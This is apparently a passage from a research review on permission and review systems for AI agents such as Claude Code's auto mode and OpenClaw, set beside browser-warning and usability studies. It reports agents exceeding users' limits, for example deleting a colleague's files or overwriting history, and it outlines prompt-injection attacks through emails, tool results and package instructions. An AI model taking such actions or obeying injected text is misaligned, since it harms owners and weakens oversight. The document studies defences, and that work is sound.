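Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode as a research preview on March 24 and recorded its general release on July 10. On August 14 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, including Pro, Max and Team. People who had chosen another mode kept it, though they could get a one-time prompt to switch. By November, auto mode was the default on every plan for new sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

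On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would start rolling out the following week as the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. This brought automatic review to many people who don't write code. Anthropic had published safety figures only for Claude Code, so those figures don't measure how well the reviewer judges a message to a landlord or a change to a family calendar.

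Claude Code users can leave auto mode by pressing Shift and Tab, but there is no published count of how many have done so. Even a very low count would be hard to interpret, because auto mode removes an annoyance and its mistakes are mostly invisible, so people might keep it even if it protected them poorly.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real work. It used Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action and how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10. Deleting rows from a company's live database would score 7 for severity.

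Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval had the higher rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Auto mode was still optional and people chose when to use it, so the comparison was not randomised. A developer might well have used it for routine work and switched to manual approval before touching a live database, where mistakes do more damage. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems themselves. If users were already doing that, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if both methods were equally good at preventing it.

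The percentages also leave out every session that the safety systems did not flag. If each mode had 10,000 sessions, with 200 flagged under manual approval and 1,000 under auto mode, then at Anthropic's rates about 13 manual sessions and 24 auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would look safer among flagged sessions but cause more harm overall. These session counts are invented. Anthropic did not publish the real ones, which could just as easily show that auto mode causes less harm.

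Some commands in the manual sessions may have run under broad allow rules without anyone seeing a prompt, so part of the 6.3% may reflect a lack of review rather than bad decisions by reviewers. Anthropic could have avoided most of these problems by giving auto mode to a random half of new users in August and comparing harm between the two groups across all their sessions.

### What the reviewer doesn't know

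Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The reviewer missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one case, the user had asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated that as permission to overwrite the project's history.

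*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, contains programming and server tasks with a clear goal but deliberately vague limits. On these tasks, auto mode let through most of the actions that went too far. Some of these actions never reached the reviewer because the agent edited project files instead of running a command. The tasks were a stress test, so the results don't show how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

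In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to find out why reviewers fail. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, and the agent tries to delete a colleague's. The reviewer approved this, but blocked the same action when the user asked the agent to delete only the user's own files.

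Of 143 actions that went too far, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. After Yang and colleagues added the missing limits, the reviewers in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code approved 8–26% of these actions, down from 67–92%. The reviewers also wrongly blocked fewer permitted actions. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help, because a model cannot enforce a limit it has not been given.

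The limits Yang and colleagues used were complete and correct because they came from the benchmark's answer key. Real users would forget some limits, but they might recognise a colleague's file in a permission prompt even if they hadn't thought to mention it beforehand. Automatic review loses that knowledge unless the reviewer or the agent asks the user. Auto mode makes that loss more likely because it encourages the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions.

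Withholding tool results from the reviewer also has a drawback, because the reviewer may need them to judge an action. A command to cancel job 4172 doesn't show who owns the job, and the agent may have learned that from an earlier search. Yang and colleagues tested a reviewer that received the user's limits but no tool results, and it missed 60% of the wrongful job cancellations. When it also received the results, it missed 4%. But an attacker's instructions would also appear in those results, and Yang and colleagues did not test the reviewers against such attacks.

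Anthropic reports that none of 720 prompt injection attempts in an outside evaluation succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. This is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models in bypass mode, which has no reviewer.

Willison accepts that automatic review is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a software package's instructions tell the agent to download files before running a test. The command looks like normal preparation, but the program it downloads steals data. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop this, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

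Whether auto mode is an improvement therefore depends on what it replaces. Anthropic calls it a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise use bypass mode, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully check every action.

### Predicting each user's own choices

Auto mode applies largely the same standards for every user. A predictor would instead learn what a particular person tends to allow and answer as that person would.

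The main test of this idea is *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, which Yuhao Wu and colleagues published in November 2025. They analysed how 203 people responded to short scenarios about an imagined assistant. For each request to share data, people could answer always, just this once, not this time or never.

Preferences varied widely by context. People chose "always" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment but 22.2% of those about finance. Even within travel, they chose it for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar and 17.8% of those involving online storage, which held documents such as passport scans. A single rule for all travel data would have suited few people.

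People also differed from one another. They split almost evenly over whether to share account logins or employment details, while nearly everyone made the same choice about their music history. But individuals were often consistent within a category. About 85% of participants either allowed every entertainment request or refused every one, and about as many did so for smart-home devices. Only 32% to 44% did so for shopping, finance and travel.

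The predictor combined two methods. One gave a language model the person's past decisions along with details such as age, education and attitude to privacy. The other looked for people who had made similar decisions and suggested what those people had chosen. Together, the two methods predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that approved every request would have scored 69.3%, the share that participants had allowed in the test. For a new user with no past decisions, the predictor scored slightly worse, at 66.9%. After seeing a person's answers for one to four tasks, it reached 77.7%.

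The predictor's errors included approving about 15% of the requests that participants had permanently refused. Using only its high-confidence predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of decisions, so the user would still have to answer about three prompts in four.

The test also left out the "just this once" and "not this time" answers, which made up more than half of all answers. These may be the hardest to predict, since the person had declined to set a lasting rule.

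Details about a person seem to be a poor substitute for past decisions. In *PrivacySim*, Flemings and Annavaram (2026) gave nine language models the background, experience and stated privacy attitudes of 1,000 people from five earlier studies, including the one by Wu and colleagues. The best model matched 40.4% of their answers. It usually had to pick the exact answer from four or five options, so the score isn't comparable with Wu and colleagues' yes-or-no results. People with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict, which is a problem for a tool meant for the owners of AI agents.

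Even a perfect predictor of users' decisions would repeat their mistakes. When Wu and colleagues had the assistant ask for data it didn't need, people who mistakenly thought the data was necessary shared it about 78% of the time, so a predictor trained on those answers would learn to overshare.

User fatigue would make this worse, because a predictor trained on Claude Code users' answers to permission prompts would learn to approve nearly everything. The privacy questions and warnings in Wu and colleagues' study probably made people answer more carefully than Claude Code users do. A real product would have to collect decisions under similar conditions, or give more weight to those a user had clearly thought about.

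### The same rules and the same mistakes

In Claude Code, the command `claude auto-mode defaults` prints the full lists of what the automatic reviewer blocks and allows, and users can add exceptions, trusted locations and actions it must never approve. The common objection that users can't see or change the rules of automatic review is therefore only partly true of Claude Code. Its users have more control than Michael and Roesner found in ChatGPT's agent mode.

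But users can't change the instructions that tell the reviewer how to interpret an action or decide whether someone agreed to it. Outsiders can't easily check them either. *Ajar* (2026), which compares defences for agents, had to test auto mode inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released its source code. A printed list of rules about code branches and cloud servers is also little help to someone who wants to know whether an agent may answer the school's emails.

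Mistakes are harder to fix with settings when many users share the same reviewer. If an attacker sent the same malicious email to 1,000 owners, and each had a 13.6% chance of refusing the resulting command, as in Anthropic's experiment, about 136 would stop it, and some of them might warn the others. If all 1,000 instead relied on one reviewer that catches 89% of dangerous commands on average, it might protect nearly everyone from this email or almost no one. The attacker could also test different versions on a private copy of the agent until one got past the reviewer.

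A shared reviewer is also quicker to fix. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with invented cases and told Anthropic which ones had succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer. In a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic can send such a fix to every user at once, whereas each tired user would have to learn to be more careful.

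### Automatic review in OpenClaw

OpenClaw also has automatic review, but it is off by default. OpenClaw's *Safer Than YOLO* introduced it as an optional auto mode, and the developers said they might make it the default for more users if it proved useful. They had not done so as of November.

In July, a new OpenClaw installation did not use auto mode, although the manual described it for coding agents under the heading "Recommended default". An owner has to turn it on with `openclaw config set tools.exec.mode auto` and then restart the gateway.

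The announcement says the reviewer receives the command, the folder it would run in and some technical details, but doesn't mention the owner's request. If that list is complete, the reviewer can judge whether a command looks risky but not whether the owner wanted it. For example, a command to delete a folder of old invoices may look the same whether the owner asked for it or a stranger did in an email.

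OpenClaw compensates by asking the owner more readily. If its reviewer is unsure or returns no answer, the owner gets a permission prompt, which can arrive in a chat app such as Telegram.

Owners can choose a stronger model for reviewing commands than for everyday work. Unless they do, the agent's own model reviews its commands and may repeat its mistakes. The review covers only commands run on the owner's machine, so it may not cover an email that the agent sends through a separate mail tool.

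Owners who run OpenAI's models through Codex can use that program's reviewer instead. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it handles only requests that would otherwise go to a person. But by default, OpenClaw also starts local Codex sessions without approvals, so that unattended jobs don't stall waiting for approval. Turning on OpenClaw's auto mode switches those sessions to reviewed approvals.

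## Which designs lead people to safer settings?

Even with automatic review, owners still decide whether to allow commands that OpenClaw's reviewer can't judge, which mailbox to connect, and whether to turn on the sandbox. The way a program presents these choices can affect what people do. The best measurements of this effect come from tests of browser warnings and pop-up boxes, which researchers ran years before OpenClaw existed.

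### A warning that favours the safe choice

Most users dismissed Chrome's identity warning in 2013, but it later became much more effective. Google first tested six versions across 130,754 warnings (*Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning*), then redesigned the whole page (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, *Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015).

Their first aim was to help people understand the warning. They replaced an explanation that the certificate came from "an entity that is not trusted by your computer's operating system" with a statement that attackers might be trying to steal the user's information, such as passwords or credit card details. The reading level, measured by a standard formula, fell from eleventh grade to between sixth and seventh.

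The new warning text barely helped. In short online surveys, the researchers asked what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email. With the new text, 49.2% correctly answered that a hacker might read the email, compared with 37.7% for the old text. But there were only two answers to choose from, so guessing would have scored 50%. Most people also overestimated which data was at risk, whichever browser's text they read.

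The new page also looked different. A bright blue button took the user away from the site, while the link to continue was plain grey text that appeared only after a click on "Advanced". To separate the effect of the look from the effect of the words, the researchers randomly assigned versions to users of pre-release Chrome for a month in 2014:

| Text | Look | Warnings that users heeded |
|---|---|---|
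| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new wording raised the share of heeded warnings by about one percentage point, and the new look raised it by another 26. Google released the grey version to all users in August 2014, and the share rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% around the end of the year. Each of these figures covers more than 20 million warnings.

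The effect lasted, but most Chrome users saw at most one of these warnings a month, so they had little chance to get used to the new page. Someone who answers 30 permission prompts a day would see more prompts in a week than most of those users would see warnings in several years.

Felt and colleagues also couldn't tell which warnings concerned real attacks. Some people who turned back were probably avoiding harmless sites with faulty certificates. Others may have missed the "Advanced" link or opened the site in another browser.

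A design like this pushes everyone towards the same answer, so it suits choices where the designer knows which answer is usually better. With most permission prompts, the designer doesn't know. A bright "Deny" button on every prompt would lead owners to refuse harmless commands, which would soon give them a good reason to turn the prompts off. The same approach makes more sense during setup, where OpenClaw could put its cautious preset on the bright button and full access behind "Advanced". It might also work for the few commands that automatic review has already flagged as risky.

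### Making people look at the fact that matters

Another approach makes people read the important part of a message but leaves the choice to them. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) tested this on people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks.

Participants thought they were reviewing online games. The researchers secretly ran the third game's website, which displayed what looked like a Windows box asking to install Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plug-in. The box named the publisher as "Microsoft" for some people and "Miicr0s0ft" for others. With an ordinary box, 63% of those shown the real name installed the program, as did 61% of those shown the fake one, even though the name was the only clue to the danger.

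The researchers then tried "attractors", which draw the eye to the name. Some only changed its colours. Others disabled the install button until the user had waited, moved the mouse across the name or typed it out.

A separate experiment tested whether attractors survive repetition. Participants had five minutes to click "yes" in a box as many times as they could. Halfway through, a line that had only been counting their clicks changed to an instruction to press "no" and finish early. The last column below shows how many obeyed the first time it appeared:

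| Version of the box | Installed the fake program | Installed it and couldn't name the publisher | Noticed the new instruction after many repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 61% | 51% | 14% |
| Yellow text on black | 39% | 32% | 15% |
| Moving highlight and a five-second wait | 31% | 15% | 59% |
| Swipe the mouse across the text | 36% | 26% | 58% |
| Retype the text | 32% | 8% | 73% |

Bright colours worked on people seeing them for the first time but were useless after repetition. The versions that delayed people did much better. They also didn't simply scare people off, since 60% of those who had to retype the name still installed the program when it really came from Microsoft.

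Noticing the fake name did not always stop people from installing the program. Of the 96 people who had to type the name out, 31 installed the program anyway, and 23 of those could identify the name afterwards. In pilot tests, people who noticed the name and carried on often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

Swiping alone had no statistically clear effect on installations. In another experiment, a game asked for access to every file on the computer, and most versions were tested on fewer than 40 people. Only retyping had a clear effect in that experiment, and only on the share of people who granted access without knowing what they had granted.

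All the participants in the repetition experiment had seen the box many times before it changed, so the results couldn't show how much the repetition had reduced their attention. *Harder to Ignore?*, a 2014 follow-up by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, added groups who had seen the box only a few times. With the ordinary box, heavy repetition cut the share who responded to the change to about a third. With the two attractors that made people interact with the text, repetition caused no decline.

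Busse, Fahl and colleagues (2019) repeated part of this work in *Replication* and confirmed that both repetition and attractors matter. They then tested the effect of money in a study of 1,236 people. Participants earned a small bonus for clicking past a false alarm and lost everything they had collected if they clicked past a real warning. They made fewer mistakes when money was at stake, and larger bonuses had a stronger effect. A first loss also made people a little more careful for a while.

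That result suggests that Anthropic's testers might have caught more of the dangerous commands if they had been using their own machines. But Busse and colleagues' participants had responding to the boxes as their main task, whereas an agent's owner is usually trying to get something else done.

None of these experiments lasted longer than a single session, so nobody knows whether swiping would still work after six months. Swiping also takes time. The first swipe took a median of 37 seconds because people had to learn how, and practised users still lost three or four seconds each time. At 30 prompts a day, that comes to roughly nine to twelve hours a year.

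Attractors would also be harder to use with agents because the designer may not know what to highlight. When someone installs a program, the publisher's name is always in the same place. In an agent's permission prompt, the danger may lie in the recipient, the attached file or a script that the command runs. Players of the approval game described earlier usually approved `npm run analyze` because the warning sign was in the log above it. Making them retype the command would have drawn their attention to the part that looked harmless.

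Requiring a swipe is more promising for emails. An owner who had to swipe across the recipient's address before the agent could send a message would at least have looked at the address.

### Fewer requests, and permissions that expire

Browser and phone makers have also tried asking users for permission less often. Since 2020, Chrome has replaced the pop-up asking to allow website notifications with a small icon for people who usually refuse and on sites where most visitors refuse. Android 11, released the same year, let people grant access to the camera, microphone or location for one use only. It also began taking permissions back from apps that the user had not opened for months.

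The pop-up experiments support asking users for permission less often, though the cut may have to be drastic. In the 2013 study, one group saw the ordinary box 22 times before it changed, and only 13% noticed the change, no better than the 14% among people who had clicked through the box for two and a half minutes. A developer can see 22 permission prompts in a morning. Reducing 100 prompts a day to 30 would save time, but it might not make anyone read the remaining 30 more carefully.

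Chrome's quieter notification request works because users lose almost nothing by ignoring it, since a website still works without notifications. But an agent may leave a job unfinished if its owner doesn't notice a request, so owners can't ignore requests in the same way.

One-time permission has the opposite problem. It stops an app from keeping access it needed only once, but the app has to ask again next time. If an agent needed new permission for every email, its owner would be back to answering prompts all day.

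Taking back unused permissions seems easier to copy. OpenClaw could disconnect any account the agent hadn't used for three months, or delete any standing rule that no command had matched. Few owners would notice, and a stranger who later hijacked the agent would find less to steal. But a broad rule in daily use would never expire. A developer who lets an agent run any Python code, for example, probably relies on that rule every day.

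IMDA similarly recommends giving the agent passwords and keys that allow access only to what it needs, last a short time and stop working after use, and regularly replacing any long-lived ones. A company can automate this, but a hobbyist would have to create new keys by hand and paste them into the right place. If they forgot, the agent would stop working.

### Approving a plan instead of every step

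An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan before starting. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3% of individual permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely.

Users may well pay more attention to plans than to single actions, but the gap in rejection rates could exist even if they didn't. A plan contains many actions, and one bad action is enough for a user to reject it. Suppose a user would object to 3% of actions, whether shown singly or in a plan, and each plan contains 16 actions. If the objections are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.97¹⁶, or about 39%. The 16 was chosen to make the numbers match, and real plans vary in length, but the calculation shows that the two rejection rates can differ by a factor of 13 without any difference in attention.

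Anthropic doesn't say why people reject plans. Poor quality is probably the more common reason, as it seems to be when users interrupt Claude Code while it's working. A developer may reject a plan because it would change the wrong part of the program or leave out a test.

Rejecting a plan also lets a user rule out a whole approach, which refusing a single command doesn't do. Salerno and colleagues recommend that agents distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out an approach. An agent that can't delete a folder with one command may try another. A user who rejects the plan to delete the folder rules out both commands, provided the agent respects the decision.

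Plans have safety weaknesses too. They usually describe what the agent intends to do without giving the exact commands, so "Tidy up the downloads folder" could mean moving files or deleting them. The user also approves the plan before the agent has read the emails or web pages the task involves, so reviewing the plan can't reveal a prompt injection in them. Approval would protect against an injection only if the software then blocked every action outside the plan.

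Checking the agent's work partway through a task avoids some of these problems. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use existing agents. When something went wrong, most went back through the steps to find the first mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. Seven of the eight disliked being able to check only at the end. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

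The researchers then built a mathematical model that picks the checkpoints with the shortest expected total time. Its inputs are how often the agent gets a step right and how long it takes to check the work, find a mistake and redo the steps.

One task in the study was filling a shopping cart in eight steps, each of which takes 20 seconds to redo. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent redoes only three steps, which takes 60 seconds. The extra check is worthwhile if it takes less than 80 seconds. It saves no time if the mistake comes at step 8.

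If the shopping agent gets 87.5% of steps right, as assumed in the model, its chance of getting all eight right is 0.875⁸, or about 34%.

In the main study, 48 people from a university community supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task once with the model's checkpoints and once with a check only at the end. The checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. They reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early, but increased it by about 4.5% when the mistake came late. People also spent less time on each check because they had fewer steps to look through.

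Participants' opinions of the checkpoints were even more favourable than these measurements. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the checkpoints, and 83% agreed that they helped prevent harmful errors. But the study contained no harmful errors. The agents left an out-of-stock item unreplaced, for example, or picked up a tomato when they needed an onion. Mistakes also occurred in six of each person's seven tasks, so participants had much more reason to look for them than an owner whose agent does something dangerous once a year.

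People's stated preferences could also conflict with what would have helped them. Many considered shopping a simple task that needed few checks, but agents often failed at it.

A personal agent's mistakes can often do worse than waste time. For example, a user can't take back an email sent to the wrong person. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions should account for financial and other harm, and that high-stakes actions might need a mandatory check however reliable the agent seems. In the iPad example, the owner could let the agent search the mailbox without interruption and check only before it messages the sibling. The Virginia Tech students who tried OpenClaw wanted much the same.

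### Limiting the damage

Every design described so far relies on a person making a good decision at the right moment. Containment limits the harm an agent can cause when nobody makes that decision. The owner sets it up once, and it works equally well whether or not they are watching.

A separate computer is probably the easiest form of isolation for a non-expert to understand. It keeps the agent away from the photos, tax documents and saved passwords on the everyday laptop, and it requires money more than skill. 1Password, which makes a password manager, describes a customer who installed OpenClaw on a main laptop, then "got spooked by how much it could touch". The customer moved it to a separate Mac mini and, treating it like a new employee, gave it its own email and 1Password accounts. This is a rare example of an owner tightening a setup after noticing what the agent could reach, but it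 is a single story from a company that sells 1Password accounts.

The owner then has a second computer to maintain. According to IMDA, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by late April 2026, over 100 of them rated high in severity. A Mac mini that isn't updated will gradually become easier to attack.

Giving an agent its own accounts protects things that giving it a separate computer can't. Creating a new email address takes a few minutes and no special knowledge, but the new mailbox is empty. An owner can partly fix this with a rule that forwards certain messages, such as those from the children's school. The agent could then send homework reminders, and anyone who hijacked it would find little besides school emails. But the agent still couldn't find the iPad receipt unless the owner had thought to forward messages from the shop.

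IMDA also advises against a single all-powerful agent and suggests several with narrow jobs, such as one for the calendar and another for coding. A malicious email to one agent would then not endanger everything. But a hobbyist who struggled to set up the first agent would have to repeat the setup for each additional one.

Read-only access lets the agent look at an account without changing it. The owner can sometimes set this up just by choosing an option when connecting the account, but IMDA notes that not every application offers one. The agent can't send or file anything in that account, so the owner has to do the last step. Read-only access also doesn't keep the contents secret, because if the agent can open web pages, an injected instruction could make it send private text to a stranger by putting the text into a web address.

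A sandbox is the hardest safeguard for a non-expert to set up. It can keep the agent out of most files and networks on the owner's computer, but turning it on usually means installing container software such as Docker and editing settings. Because programs can escape from a basic container, IMDA recommends also restricting which outside addresses the agent can contact, which requires the user to know which addresses the agent needs.

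Safety also depends on which parts of the agent are isolated from each other. The OpenClaw project points out that if an owner puts the whole agent inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer), the passwords and the command line are still in there together. An injected command couldn't reach the rest of the computer, but it could still use the email password. The project presents its own design, which separates a trusted gateway from the place where commands run, as better. But OpenClaw's sandbox is off by default, so owners get that protection only if they change the settings.

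Some products do the difficult part of the setup for the user. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* describes NemoClaw, which installs OpenClaw and a security layer with a single command. *From Laptop to Organization*, from UNU C3 at the United Nations University, describes ready-made isolated workspaces and gives the example of an event organiser who sets up 200 so that participants don't have to configure their own. These products make containment the default, and most people would probably keep it as long as it didn't get in their way. Both descriptions come from the organisations that built the systems.

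Containment may also make people less careful. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners' permission decisions depend partly on the environment the agent runs in, so an owner may approve more requests once a sandbox is on. That is sensible if the isolation holds and covers everything at risk, but a sandbox doesn't protect an owner who approves every email the agent asks to send.

### Does official advice change anyone's settings?

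Singapore's guidance is among the most detailed available to OpenClaw owners. IMDA wrote it for individuals and businesses, with help from government agencies and companies such as Microsoft, Tencent and Grab. An ordinary owner could follow some of it, such as installing updates and using only skills from known publishers. Other parts need a professional, such as sending all the agent's outgoing traffic through a separate program that inspects it, or giving the agent only placeholder passwords and having an intermediary swap in the real ones.

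Its most useful advice for non-experts may be to test the limits they have set. Owners can ask the agent to open a file it shouldn't be able to read, or ask it to "clean up the folder" and see whether it stops for approval before deleting anything. IMDA adds that they should test in different situations, including long, multi-step tasks. Yue's tests on a small inbox didn't include a task like that.

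IMDA gives no figures on how many people follow the guidance, and others can't easily find out because there is so little data on OpenClaw owners' settings. The lack of data also makes it hard to judge OpenClaw's own security audit. The audit can list dangerous settings, but the owner has to know it exists, run it and understand the results. Owners who do all that were probably fairly careful to begin with, so even if their settings are good, that wouldn't prove the audit improved them.

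Zheng and colleagues try to remove some of these obstacles with Aegis4All, a standalone skill that checks an OpenClaw installation, enforces rules of behaviour and guides the owner through repairs. It could help people who know something is wrong but not how to fix it. However, a skill works through the agent it is meant to restrain. IMDA advises keeping the most important safeguards where the agent can't change them, because an agent that can turn off its own controls isn't contained. A skill is therefore better suited to finding unsafe settings than to enforcing rules.

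In Chrome, clearer wording hardly changed what people did, but a prominent button changed it a lot. This is a reason to expect little from advice alone. Researchers could test whether the same is true of personal agents by giving one group of owners the audit's list of problems and another group the same list with a button to fix each one. If the second group had much tighter settings a month later, the wording of the advice would matter less than how easy it was to follow.

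### How the designs compare

| Design | Evidence | People studied | Effect | Tested on personal agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning page that favours the safe choice | Measured in a randomised trial and after release (Felt and colleagues) | Chrome users | Heeded warnings rose from 31% to 58% in the trial, and the gain after release lasted at least four months | No |
| Swiping across or retyping the key text | Measured in online experiments (Bravo-Lillo and colleagues) | Paid online workers | 58–73% noticed a change after many repetitions, compared with 14% | No |
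| Fewer repetitions | Measured in an online experiment (Bravo-Lillo and colleagues) | Paid online workers | About three times as many people responded to a change | No |
| Approving whole plans | Company usage data (Anthropic) | Claude Code users | 39% of plans rejected, compared with 3% of single prompts, for unknown reasons | No, on a coding agent |
| Checkpoints during a task | Measured time and stated preference (Zhou and colleagues) | 48 people from a university community | 13.5% less time, and 81% preferred it | Only on simulated agents, without dangerous actions |
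| Separate machine or accounts | Official advice (IMDA) and one customer's story (1Password) | OpenClaw owners | One owner moved the agent off a main laptop | Used with OpenClaw, but not in a trial |
| Sandbox or read-only access | Official advice (IMDA) | OpenClaw owners | No figures on how many owners adopt it | Recommended for OpenClaw, without a trial of what owners do |
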